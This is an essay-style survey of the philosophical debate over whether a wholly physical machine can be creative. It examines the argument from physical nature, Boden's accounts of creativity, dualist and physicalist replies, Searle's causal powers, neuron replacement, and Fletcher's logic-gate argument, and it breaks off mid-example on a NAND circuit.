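# Can a physical machine be creative? The argument from what machines are and the reply from what they produce

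## The claim and the words it depends on

Computers now write poems, make pictures, compose music and prove theorems. Philosophers of mind, psychologists, computer scientists and artists have asked whether this is creativity or only resembles it. Some say no machine could ever be creative, however good its work, because a machine is only a physical object. Their critics reply that they are looking at the wrong thing, because a maker's creativity shows in what it makes.

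The British philosopher Margaret Boden (1936–2025), whose book *The Creative Mind* set many of the terms of the debate, began its 2004 edition with the popular version of the argument. Creativity, many people feel, is a marvel of the human mind, whereas computers are "basically just tin-cans", so the two can have nothing to do with each other. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, reports this view in order to reject it. As it stands it is more a picture than an argument. It becomes an argument once someone supplies the missing step:

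1. A machine is a wholly physical object.
2. No wholly physical object can be creative.
3. So no machine can be creative.

This is the argument from physical nature. It is valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 must accept 3. Few people would deny that a computer is entirely physical, so whether the argument succeeds depends almost entirely on premise 2, and the tin-can picture gives no reason to believe it. Premise 2 covers every physical object, whatever its material, which makes it a stronger claim than the view that brain tissue can support creativity and silicon cannot. It also faces the objection that human brains are physical objects too.

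The conclusion is an in-principle claim, meaning a claim that something could never happen, not just that it hasn't happened yet. People who say that computers aren't creative often mean something much weaker, that the machines they have seen aren't very good at it. In 2004 Boden's best example of a program that combined ideas was JAPE, which produced punning riddles of a type familiar to eight-year-olds. She estimated that a subtle one-off joke would require a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and equally subtle ways of linking ideas and judging the links. She thought this possible in principle but advised readers not to expect it soon. About twenty years later the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4, a language model from the company OpenAI, for a twelve-line poem on whether AI is genuinely creative. He judged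 the rhymed verses to be no great work of art, but not bad either. Results like that weaken a complaint about present machines but don't affect the argument from physical nature, because the machine that produced the poem is exactly as physical as the one that produced the puns.

People also confuse the in-principle claim with a prediction about what computers will produce. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, observed that many people, including some hard-headed scientists, deny that a computer could ever be creative, and typically mean that no computer could produce work that even *seemed* creative. One good enough program would refute this prediction, and Boden thought that existing programs had already done so. The claim that no computer would "really" be creative, even if its work matched the best that people have done, is different, and Boden classed it as philosophical.

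### What "creative" means

Premise 2 is hard to assess without a definition of "creative". Most psychologists start from what they call the standard definition. *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) quotes a 2012 wording by the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Other writers replace "original" with "novel" or "unusual", and "effective" with "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate". The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. The definition excludes a faithful copy of a good map, which is useful but not original, and a random string of letters, which may be new but is worthless. Kant had already remarked that there can be original nonsense.

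The requirement of value causes the most trouble. Robert Weisberg, another psychologist, wants to drop it because judgements of value change over time, so a painting could become creative decades after it was finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) adds the standard counterexample of ingenious instruments of torture, which seem creative but are hardly good. To repair the requirement, the philosopher Berys Gaut asks only that a thing be good of its kind. Abraham would replace effectiveness with "satisfying", which a researcher can test by asking either the audience or the creator. For a machine's work, the audience is easy to ask, but asking the machine presupposes that it can find anything satisfying, which many sceptics would deny.

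Boden's own definition adds a third condition. She calls people creative when they can produce ideas or artifacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". She also treats creativity as a matter of degree, so the useful question about an idea is how creative it is and in which ways. The argument from physical nature doesn't allow for degrees, because it holds that no machine is creative at all.

"New" needs further explanation, because an idea can be new to one person and old to everyone else. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for "historical") if it is also new in human history. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, so the girl's idea is P-creative but not H-creative.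 It would be odd to think her unimaginative because of a play she hasn't read. Boden thinks psychologists should study P-creativity, since the puzzle is how anyone reaches an idea they have never had before, and whether someone else had it first has no bearing on that.

The P sense is slightly awkward to apply to machines, because "new to the one who has it" suggests that there is someone to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem by comparing a program's output with the same program's earlier output, a test that a physical object can clearly pass.

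Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Shakespeare's line linking sleep and knitting is an example. Both are ordinary, and the link makes sense because knitting can mend a torn sleeve as sleep mends a worried mind.

Exploratory creativity works within an existing style of thinking, such as the sonnet or tonal music. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space, a set of mostly unspoken rules that determines what is possible. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) gives an example from Dickens, who described Scrooge with seven adjectives in a row before the noun. English grammar had always allowed this, though a reader might never have noticed.

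Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. The chemist Kekulé had assumed that all organic molecules were built on strings of carbon atoms. He dropped that assumption when he proposed that benzene was a ring.

In 2009 Boden argued that AI could model all three kinds of creativity, and that the combinational kind, which comes most easily to people, was the hardest for computers. Any program can pair up stored ideas indefinitely, but the programs of the time lacked the background knowledge that makes a pairing like Shakespeare's apt.

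Neither the standard definition of creativity nor Boden's mentions what the creator is made of. So neither definition makes premise 2 true, and its defender needs a further condition that physical objects fail to meet. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) reports several that theorists have proposed: imagination, emotion, understanding, curiosity and, above all, that the agent act intentionally. For any of these, the defender must show both that creativity requires it and that nothing wholly physical could ever satisfy it. Even a very good argument that present-day programs have no intentions would be only part of what the defender has to show.

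### Persons, processes and products

People apply the word "creative" to persons, processes and products. In 1961 the psychologist Mel Rhodes organized these uses into a scheme and added a fourth category, "press", for the surrounding environment. Researchers still use his scheme. For example, *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) adopts it but covers only products such as paintings and chess games.

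Suppose a machine prints a new sonnet, and readers who know many sonnets find it surprising and value it. As a product, the sonnet is creative by either definition.

Readers can't tell from a sonnet alone whether the process that produced it was creative. The machine may have strung words together at random for a month while a filter discarded everything that didn't scan and rhyme. Or it may have tried an image, dropped it because it clashed with an earlier line, and found a better one. Many people would call only the second process creative, even though both could produce the same sonnet.

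A separate question is whether the machine itself is creative in the sense that a poet is. Some philosophers take a person's creativity to be a standing disposition. On that view, one good sonnet might not be enough for even a human to count as creative. Others would credit the programmer. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between output that people judge novel or valuable, programs that imitate a creative process such as analogy, and the conclusion that a machine is genuinely creative.

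These verdicts may not be independent of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most definitions start with the product and count a person or a process as creative for yielding creative products. The product-first view keeps this order and judges creativity by whether the output is new and valuable. Some philosophers reverse this order. They imagine someone who finds a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach and thinks it creative, then learns that wind and waves put the stones there. These philosophers argue that the person can still find the stones beautiful but must stop calling the arrangement creative. If they are right, the same applies to the sonnet, and a discovery about the machine could change the verdict on the poem even though its text stays the same.

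### Boden's four questions

Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a computing machine designed by Charles Babbage, remarked that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People often quote this against the idea of a creative computer. Boden thought that the discussion around it mixed up four questions, which she named the Lovelace questions. In paraphrase:

1. Can ideas from computing help to explain human creativity?
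2. Could a computer, now or later, appear to be creative?
3. Could a computer, now or later, appear to recognise creativity?
4. Could a computer really be creative, however impressive its performance?

Boden regarded questions 1 to 3 as scientific and answered yes to each. She regarded question 4 as philosophical, or more exactly as a tangle of several philosophical problems, and pointed out that a person can consistently answer yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth.

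The argument from physical nature answers only question 4 on the list. The words "however impressive its performance" exclude the machine's work from consideration. Boden describes people who would refuse to call a computer creative even if it produced theories as ground-breaking as Einstein's, or music as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth. Such people can agree that the computer would appear creative, but they deny that this has any bearing on whether it is creative.

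Performance bears directly on question 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between "weak" artificial creativity, which is behaving as if creative, and "strong" artificial creativity, which is genuinely being creative. The entry calls it reasonable to conclude that some programs already have the weak kind, since they produce things that are new for them and that galleries, record labels and audiences value.

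Even on question 2, Boden thought that the finished work could mislead. Her example is a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter described in 1963. It proved that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are also equal. The usual method is to draw a line from A that cuts the triangle in half and then compare the halves. The program instead compared the whole triangle with itself, read in the opposite order. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is common to both readings, so triangle ABC is congruent to triangle ACB and the angles at B and C are equal. The written proof is the same as the elegant one that the mathematician Pappus found in the fourth century.

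Pappus, however, had imagined lifting the triangle off the page and setting it back down in its own outline, which requires a third dimension that Euclid's plane geometry doesn't have. The program represented the triangle only as a list of three letters and found the proof by brute-force search. Boden concluded that the program's workings were not at all creative, and that anyone answering question 2 has to consider how a result was produced as well as the result itself.

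This concession is striking from someone so friendly to the idea of creative computers, but it doesn't support premise 2. Boden rates the program lower because its search is blind and it has no spatial representation. Another program might do better on both counts and be just as physical.

In 2009 Boden held that question 4 has no clear answer. *Creativity and AI*, a conference paper written in response to her, reports that she came to tie "real" creativity to autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness, and objects that this makes humans the standard for creativity. Whether or not that objection is right, these conditions are capacities, and someone still has to argue that no physical object could have them.

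People who agree entirely about what a machine has done can still disagree about whether it was creative. Langland-Hassan takes GPT-4's poem, together with a picture from the image generator Midjourney, as strong prima facie evidence of creativity, meaning evidence that stands unless something defeats it. Someone who accepts the argument from physical nature can like the same poem just as much and regard it as no evidence at all. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) describes a wider pattern of this sort, in which sceptics look to the programmers and algorithms behind a work and proponents look to the work's qualities. A better poem would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides dispute whether evidence of creativity comes from what the maker is and how it works or from what it produces.

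## Does being a physical object rule out creativity?

Premise 2 of the argument from physical nature was that no wholly physical object can be creative. But a brain is a physical object, and most people who study the mind now think that there is nothing more to a person than the physical. Put a poet where the machine was and the argument runs just as smoothly:

1. A human being is a wholly physical object.
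2. No wholly physical object can be creative.
3. So no human being can be creative.

This is the parity reply. It has the same form as the original argument, so anyone who thinks the original is valid has to think this one is too. Almost nobody accepts its conclusion, which means that the following statements can't all be true:

- No wholly physical object can be creative.
- Human beings are wholly physical objects.
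- Some human beings are creative.

If people are both creative and wholly physical, premise 2 is false. Anyone who wants to keep the premise therefore has to deny at least one of those claims.

The parity reply shows only that being a physical object can't be the reason a machine isn't creative, unless we are willing to deny Shakespeare's creativity for the same reason. It doesn't show that any machine is creative or ever will be, since some physical objects, such as bricks, are not.

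Plato came close to denying that people are creative, which hardly anyone else has done. In his dialogue *Ion*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Socrates argues that poets can't compose until a god takes their intellect away. The god is then the real author and speaks through the poet. This is compatible with premise 2, since the god isn't a physical object. But it makes the conclusion about machines much less interesting, because a computer would then be no different from Homer in lacking creativity.

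### Dualism: Descartes and La Mettrie

The remaining option is to deny that people are wholly physical. Dualists, who think minds are or contain something non-physical, can consistently keep premise 2. They can hold that poems come from the non-physical part of the poet and that computers have no such part. If they are right, the parity reply fails because its first premise is false.

Dualism alone isn't enough to rule out creative machines, though. Dualists have usually agreed that the body digests food and pulls the hand back from a flame without the soul's help. They also need a reason to think that creating requires the soul.

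René Descartes gave a reason of this kind in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), although he was writing about speech and reason, not creativity. He imagined machines that looked like human beings and copied human actions as closely as possible, and he thought two tests would still expose them. The first was conversation. A machine might utter words, and even respond to touch by asking what you wanted or crying out in pain, depending on where you touched it. But it could never arrange words in varied ways to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test was range. A machine might do many things better than people do, but it would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

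Both tests rest on something like a counting argument. Descartes held that reason is "an universal instrument" that works on any occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. A machine able to cope with everything in life would therefore need an enormous number of different organs. He called such a machine "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes. He added that the rational soul could not come from matter, so God must have created it separately.

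Descartes used a prediction about what no machine would ever do to support a claim about what machines lack. The prediction was wrong. GPT-4's poem for Langland-Hassan kept to the topic he had set, and language models now routinely do the same on nearly any subject. Descartes wrongly assumed that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. A general-purpose computer does different things with the same parts by running different programs, and a language model doesn't store a separate reply for every possible remark.

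A follower of Descartes could appeal to the test of range, since people still do some things better than any machine. But a shrinking list of things machines do worse is a much weaker reason to believe in a soul than an inability to hold a conversation would have been. The dualist could instead drop Descartes's predictions and maintain that a machine may converse perfectly well and still understand nothing. That position is also consistent, but it gives up the evidence Descartes offered.

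The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie answered Descartes about a century later in *Man a Machine*. Descartes had classed animals as machines but made an exception for people, which La Mettrie removed. He wrote that a human being is to an ape as Huygens's planetary clock is to an ordinary watch, the same kind of thing with more wheels and springs. The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical duck and, with more skill, a mechanical flute player. La Mettrie thought a talking man would take still more skill but was "no longer to be regarded as impossible". He considered thought "so little incompatible with organized matter" that it seemed to be a property of such matter, like electricity or the ability to move. He suspected that Descartes had separated soul from body only as "a ruse of style" to get the rest of his views past the theologians.

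La Mettrie's evidence was mostly about how closely thinking and the body are connected. In a portrait of Alexander Pope he saw a face convulsed with effort, because the poet's "brain is in travail". He said his own blood boiled when he lay quietly in bed planning a book, and he noted that apoplexy stops thought along with feeling. Descartes could have accepted most of this, since he held that the soul is closely united with the body, not merely lodged in it like a pilot in a ship. La Mettrie's argument is stronger when he asks why anyone should count as two things what looks so much like one. If changes in the brain already account for changes in thinking, there is little left for a separate soul to explain.

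He could not explain how matter comes to think, and he cheerfully said he was content not to know. So he gave good reasons to doubt premise 2 but did not show how a physical thing can be creative.

### Marks and the pencil

Dualism about human abilities still has defenders, including the philosopher Angus Menuge. In *Angus Menuge* (2026), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he argues that material machines can't replicate the immaterial side of human agency. He discusses five powers, among them insight and free will. If these powers are immaterial, a wholly material machine lacks them, but it is hard to show that they are immaterial.

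One of the hosts was Robert Marks, a computer scientist. The press of the Discovery Institute, a think tank known for promoting intelligent design, published his book *Non-Computable You* in 2022. Marks fully accepts the in-principle claim. In abstracts for his talks, he writes that AI "both now and in the future" will never possess emotions, creativity or understanding (Marks, 2026). He compares this limit to the impossibility of perpetual motion and of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge.

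In an excerpt from the book, Marks argues that AI is no more creative than a pencil, once creativity is properly defined. He says people bend the word to suit their purposes, so he begins by defining it as originating something new. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had replied to this kind of demand that perhaps humans do nothing new either, and that machines often surprised him. Marks thinks surprise is the wrong test. A program can surprise people because its programmer made a mistake, or because it searched a huge number of possible solutions and returned one that nobody expected, as programs that play the board game Go do. Marks gives credit for such solutions to the programmer who chose the set to search, and sees the program as the programmer's tool.

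He is also unimpressed by machines that pass for human in conversation. His example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly fooled 33% of its interrogators in 2014. Its programmers presented it as a Ukrainian teenager, which excused its bad grammar and silly answers, and it changed the subject when it had no answer.

Marks is right about Goostman, but one rigged test can't show that no machine will ever be creative. His point about credit, which resembles Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, is more serious. But it concerns the relation between programs and programmers, and it would apply equally to a program running on a non-physical computer, so it doesn't support premise 2.

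The part of his case that might help is the idea in his title, that people are non-computable. A task is computable if an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure, can carry it out. Here the comparison with trisecting an angle is useful, because mathematicians have proved that impossibility. Starting from a length of 1, a compass and straightedge can produce only lengths that one can write using whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60° would require the length cos 20°, which is a solution of

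8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

and no solution of this equation has the required form. The proof works because everyone agrees exactly on what the tools can do and what the task is.

Nobody has an equally exact definition of creativity, so nobody has a comparable proof about it. Any finite text, including *Hamlet* and every poem anyone will ever write, is trivially computable because a program can simply print it. So if something about human creativity is non-computable, it would have to be how people arrive at individual works or what they experience while doing so, rather than the works themselves.

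Even then, "non-computable" wouldn't mean "non-physical". If some process in the brain did what no algorithm can do, people would be non-computable and still wholly physical, and an engineer might one day build a device that used the same process. To reach premise 2, Marks would also have to claim that the mind is more than the brain, a question he takes up in another talk. If he is right, dualism is what excludes machines, and the pencil example only illustrates that conclusion.

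McGregor, Wiggins and Purver, in *Computational Creativity*, considered using a creative machine as an empirical test of dualism. If a program running on a physical machine made new and valuable things in a suitably creative way, there would seem to be no reason to locate creativity in an immaterial mind. But they noticed that the test is circular, because anyone who agrees that the program is really creative must already have given up the idea that creativity needs something immaterial. A committed dualist would admire a poem the program produced and still regard the program as a tool, like a pencil.

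### Can anything with a cause be new?

Another argument for Premise 2 doesn't involve souls. Physical things do what they do because of earlier causes. If a creative idea has to be really new, perhaps nothing that works this way can have one.

Carl Hausman (1985) developed this line of thought in *A Discourse on Novelty and Creation*. He held that genuine novelty must be "unaccounted for by antecedents and available knowledge". Suppose that the state of the world in 1600, together with the laws of nature, fixed every word of *Macbeth*. Then a being who knew both could have worked out the play before Shakespeare wrote it. In a sense the play was already there, and Shakespeare only unpacked it. On this view, a real creation must be something no one could have predicted or explained from earlier events, even in principle. Hausman didn't conclude that creativity is unintelligible, and he sought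 to understand it through a theory of metaphor. But if he is right about novelty, and if earlier events explain everything that physical objects do, premise 2 follows.

Stokes and Paul, in *Naturalistic Approaches to Creativity*, present two objections to Hausman's view, both drawn from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's work. First, a thing can be predicted and still be new. If someone in 1600 had correctly predicted *Macbeth*, the play would still have been new when Shakespeare finished it. Second, novelty of Hausman's kind would defy the laws of nature, so every creative act would require a miracle. People who call a design creative don't seem to be reporting a miracle. Hausman could insist that they are doing so unknowingly, but then he would be changing the meaning of "creative" more than explaining it.

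Kronfeldner first set out her own position in *Creativity naturalized* (2009). She agrees with Hausman that creativity needs some independence from the past. She disagrees about how much. Kronfeldner (2017), in *Explaining creativity*, identifies two kinds of independence, both of them partial:

- Originality is independence from an original that one might have copied. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton didn't get it from Leibniz.
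- Spontaneity is independence from what one already knows how to do. A potter who invents a technique and then uses it to make yet another pot is following a routine, even though the routine is the potter's own. Spontaneity also involves a lack of control: people can raise an arm at will but can't have a good idea at will.

Neither requires an absence of causes. Kronfeldner's example is Kekulé's benzene ring, which he said came to him as he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. (Historians have doubts about the story, and she uses it only as an illustration.) The dream could have had many natural causes. Kekulé had studied architecture, which might have trained his visual imagination, and he may have recently been to a zoo. These influences don't make the idea any less creative, because they had nothing to do with the benzene problem he was working on.

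Kronfeldner also poses a dilemma for anyone who equates creativity with freedom from causation. If everything people do has natural causes, nobody is creative. If people are free of such causes, presumably all of them are, so everybody is creative all the time, even when casting a vote. The second half is less convincing against a more careful opponent such as Hausman, who could treat freedom from causation as one requirement among several and say that the voter fails the others. The Kekulé example is a stronger objection because it suggests that people who call an idea creative aren't looking for freedom from causation.

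Hausman's requirement also does a poor job of separating minds from machines. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing in the past determines when a radioactive atom decays. If an engineer connected a Geiger counter to a program that writes verse, no one could predict the verse even in principle, but the program wouldn't be more creative. Kronfeldner likewise assumes, without argument, that causes with an element of chance can't account for originality and spontaneity.

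None of this shows that computers are creative. Kronfeldner contrasts creativity with routine, and a sceptic could accept her whole account and still object that computers only follow routines. But that objection is about how computers work and doesn't depend on their being physical.

### Parts, wholes and explanations

People often arrive at premise 2 by considering a computer's parts. A computer contains billions of transistors that switch on and off. No single transistor is creative, so they don't see how billions of them together could be.

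No neuron is creative either; it only fires or doesn't fire. An example from Descartes helps show the mistake in judging a whole by its parts. He remarked that a clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than people can. The clock tells the time because of the way each wheel drives the next, although no single wheel tells the time. Philosophers call this pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, described without mentioning their material, its functional organisation.

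Reasoning from parts to whole sometimes works. If every part of a clock is brass, the clock is brass. But telling the time depends on how the parts are organised, so no single part can do it, and neither can a heap of wheels. It therefore matters whether creativity is more like being brass or more like telling the time. For a physicalist, who thinks that everything including the mind is physical, it is more like telling the time, because the parts of a human brain aren't creative and people sometimes are. A dualist can resist this conclusion, because on that view the brain doesn't do the creating by itself. Even if the physicalist is right, it doesn't follow that transistors can have the organisation that creativity requires.

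Similarly, explaining an ability does not show that it was never there. Once people learn how a program produced a melody, they may say that it was *only* searching or *only* adjusting numbers. Boden argued that a scientific understanding of creativity would not destroy our wonder at it or make creative ideas predictable. Kronfeldner gives the example of a storm, which obeys the same natural principles as a light breeze and is still a storm after meteorologists have explained it.

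Scientists have begun to explain human insight in physical terms. In experiments by the psychologists Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship, which Stokes and Paul describe, participants received misleading hints about a set of problems. Those who left the problems to do a different task and then returned did better than those who kept working. Stokes's explanation is that connections between brain cells go on changing after a person's attention has moved elsewhere, so a solution can appear suddenly when the person returns to the problem. Other researchers have recorded brain activity while people solved word puzzles, such as finding a word that goes with "french", "car" and "shoe" (the answer is "horn"). When people reported solving a puzzle in a flash, the recordings showed a burst of fast activity over the right temporal lobe.

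A dualist can reply that these are only correlations, and Stokes and Paul concede that current neuroscience cannot fully explain any single insight. Still, no one concludes from this research that people are less creative than we thought.

This causes a problem for the Lovelace test, which Marks recommends in *Machines with Minds?*. The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord devised the test with colleagues. A program passes if it does something that neither its programmer nor another expert can explain. By the same standard, a poet would stop being creative once neuroscientists understood how the poem came about. A defender of the test could reply that the programmer's explanation matters because it shows that the idea was really the programmer's. But someone can understand how an idea was reached without having had it first, as when a teacher follows every step by which a pupil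 found a proof.

### What a physicalist would have to add

Someone can give up premise 2 without believing that computers can be creative. McGregor and colleagues make this point about giving up dualism, and Boden's early view is an example. In a review of *The Creative Mind*, Bringsjord quotes her as saying she would "probably" answer no to the last of her four questions, whether computers could really be creative, although she answered yes to the other three.

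A physicalist who takes this position needs a new premise that names a difference between machines and brains. Pointing to what machines have failed to produce so far is not enough. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a conversation less than a week after news broke that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A fellow researcher told him that AI is of course incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. A single such question from a machine would refute that observation, and hardly any human mathematicians have come up with one either.

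The main candidates are these:

- **Material.** Creativity might depend on neurons or living tissue, so that silicon can't do the job. Boden discussed a version of this under the name of the brain-stuff argument. McGregor and colleagues mention a related view on which thinking depends on having a body in an environment, though that would seem to favour robots over ordinary programs and not to exclude machines altogether.
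- **Rule-following.** Computers carry out programs, and creativity might require something that no program can specify.
- **Agency.** A creative act might have to be something that an agent does intentionally, and machines might have no intentions of their own.
- **Consciousness and understanding.** A machine might experience nothing and understand none of the symbols it handles. The philosopher John Haugeland's version was that computers don't give a damn.

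A physicalist who thinks no machine can be creative has to name something creativity requires that human brains have and no machine ever could. One candidate is neurons. Today's computers clearly contain none, but it is hard to say why writing a poem should require them. Another is consciousness, which many people already feel a real creator must have. But a physicalist believes that at least one kind of physical object is conscious, and so has to explain why no machine could be.

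## Does it matter what a machine is made of?

Someone who gives up premise 2 can still hold that some physical objects are creative, but only those with the right chemistry, which computers lack. In the last chapter of *The Creative Mind*, Boden called this the brain-stuff argument, according to which neuroprotein, the material of nerve cells, can support intelligence but metal and silicon can't. The parity reply doesn't answer this argument, because anyone who makes it already accepts that people are physical objects and that some of them are creative.

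A claim about materials might be testable. If creating things takes neurons, machines without neurons may fail to make certain things, and we can check whether they do. But the claim might also allow that such machines could make everything people make, in which case no poem or proof, however good, could count against it. People who blame the material often leave unclear what they expect machines to fail at, if anything.

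### Sodium pumps

Boden thought the brain-stuff argument could be right. Metal and silicon may not be able to do what nerve tissue does, and many jobs can be done by only a few substances. Wood, for example, can't be made into a magnet. But she saw no specific reason to believe the argument. People tend to rely instead on a feeling that brains are obviously the kind of thing that thinks and computers aren't.

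She rejected this appeal to intuition. We know that brains support thought because we know people, not because soft grey tissue looks promising. The sodium pump, for example, is a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell that moves sodium ions out of the cell and potassium ions in, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. When the cell fires, sodium rushes back in, and a pulse travels along the axon, the fibre that leads to other cells. From this explanation, we can begin to see what sodium pumps have to do with thinking, but only because they help to carry messages. The idea that sodium itself could support thought is no more intuitive than the idea that silicon could.

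Boden concluded that any material able to perform all the relevant functions could support a mind, and that only research could show whether any material besides ours can. This leaves the argument inconclusive but not refuted. Nobody has a full list of the relevant functions, and a defender of the argument might find that one of them needs living cells. That would be the specific reason Boden found missing, though it would rest on what the cells do and not just on what they contain.

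She also pointed out that the argument concerns intelligence in general, not creativity in particular. This makes it harder to defend. For most of history, everything that could do long division had neurons, but machines without neurons can now do it too. Neurons aren't necessary for long division, and anyone who thinks they are necessary for creativity needs to explain why it is different.

### Searle's causal powers

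Boden attributed the brain-stuff argument to the American philosopher John Searle, whose position is subtler. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, Searle says that a machine could of course think. If a machine is just a physical system that can perform certain operations, then brains are machines, and brains think. He says that a manufactured machine could think too. If engineers built a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, it would presumably think, because duplicating the causes should duplicate the effects.

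What he denies is that running the right program could ever be enough by itself. His premises, slightly reworded, are:

1. Brains cause minds.
2. Syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form alone, is not enough for semantics, meaning what the symbols are about.
3. Syntax is all there is to the definition of a computer program.
4. Minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things.

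Premises 2 to 4 imply that no program is sufficient by itself for a mind. With premise 1, they also imply that brains don't produce minds just by running programs. Searle adds that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares this to a diesel engine that drives a car at 75 miles an hour, which must have at least as much power as a petrol engine that does the same, but can burn a different fuel. Martians with nothing but green slime in their heads could have minds, he says, if the slime had the necessary powers.

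Most of the dispute about this argument concerns premise 2, which Searle defends with his Chinese Room thought experiment. But the question about materials depends on whether silicon lacks the power to cause a mind, and he never shows that it does. A running computer includes hardware with physical effects of its own, and to find out whether these could ever produce a mind, we would have to know which of the brain's effects produce one. An engineer can measure an engine's power output on a test bench, but we have no such test for the power to cause a mind, so it is equally hard to show that a machine has it or lacks it.

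Searle did not expect the difference to show in behaviour. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called it obvious that a computer can simulate the operations of the brain, as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. But he insisted that a simulation isn't the real thing.

A simulated poet produces a real poem that anyone can read, whereas a simulated storm produces numbers that describe rain. Searle could accept this, because his objection is that the simulation doesn't think. His argument therefore doesn't imply any difference between what people and machines can write, and no piece of writing could refute it. It bears on creativity only if creating something requires a mind in his sense, which he doesn't argue in either work.

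Searle also came to think that nothing is a computer in itself. In his view, an object computes only relative to someone who reads its physical states as symbols. He argued that on the standard definition of computation, even the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules matched the program. He allowed that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but still held that computing depends on an observer. If he is right, calling a machine "only a computer" describes how we interpret it and doesn't tell us what its material can or can't do.

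### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose that surgeons replace one of a poet's neurons with a silicon device. The device receives the same signals from neighbouring cells as the neuron did, and sends the same signals on at the same times. The other neurons therefore receive the same signals as before and behave as they did before. The surgeons then replace another neuron, and continue until they have replaced all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in the poet's brain.

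The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn put a case like this to Searle in 1980, and the philosopher David Chalmers developed it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). The poet writes the same sonnet because, at every stage, the muscles of the poet's hand receive the signals they would have received anyway. Real neurons are somewhat random, so perhaps only the probability of each possible sonnet stays the same. If the replacement is possible, the material can change without affecting the work.

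An artificial replacement for a neuron would have to copy everything about the neuron that eventually affects when other neurons fire. This includes how it responds to hormones and to chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and how it grows new connections and loses old ones. Someone who doubts that silicon could do this may be right, but the doubt is an engineering prediction about artificial neurons. A machine might write good sonnets without containing anything that works like a neuron, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

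It is much harder to say whether the poet would still experience anything. Chalmers argued that the experience would remain. If it didn't, it might vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would take the poet from a normal inner life to none, and it is hard to believe that one cell could matter so much. Or it might fade. Halfway through, the poet would look at a ripe tomato, experience only a faint red, and sincerely report a vivid one. The poet would be thinking clearly yet be badly wrong, in the same way, about every experience. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded that systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have the same experiences.

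Searle imagined a worse outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the chips go in, the patient goes blind. The doctors hold up something red and ask what he can see. He wants to shout that everything has gone dark, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers could ask where the patient's new thought, "I've gone blind", could come from, since the signals in the brain are the same as before. This objection isn't decisive for Searle, because he doesn't think the pattern of signals alone determines what someone thinks.

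Chalmers claimed only that fading experience was very hard to believe, not that it was logically impossible, so the case supports his conclusion but doesn't prove it. Some scientists lean the other way, including Seth (2026), who argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If the replacement works, the material can matter to creativity only through something that never affects the poems, such as experience. If it fails, silicon can't do some job that neurons do, and a defender of the brain-stuff argument should be able to say which one.

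None of this means that today's machines are creative. The thought experiment concerns only a machine that is a copy of a person's brain, and a language model isn't one.

### Fletcher's logic gates

Angus Fletcher, a literary scholar trained in neuroscience, argued that silicon can't do the causal thinking that literature requires. His 2021 paper in the journal *Narrative*, *Why Computers Will Never Read (or Write) Literature*, presents the argument as a logical proof. Stories depend on cause and effect, because a reader who follows a plot has to grasp that one event led to another. Fletcher thinks neurons can support such thinking. A computer's processor consists of logic gates, which compute AND, OR and NOT. These operations belong to symbolic logic, where statements are true or false together and have no order in time. Fletcher concludes that a computer can represent that A goes with B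 but never that A caused B, and that better programs won't help because the limit is in the hardware.

Fletcher is right that the definition of AND contains no before and after. But a circuit can do things that its gates can't do separately. Take the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. Connect two of them so that each one's output, Q or P, feeds into the other:

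Q = NAND(S, P)

P = NAND(R, Q)

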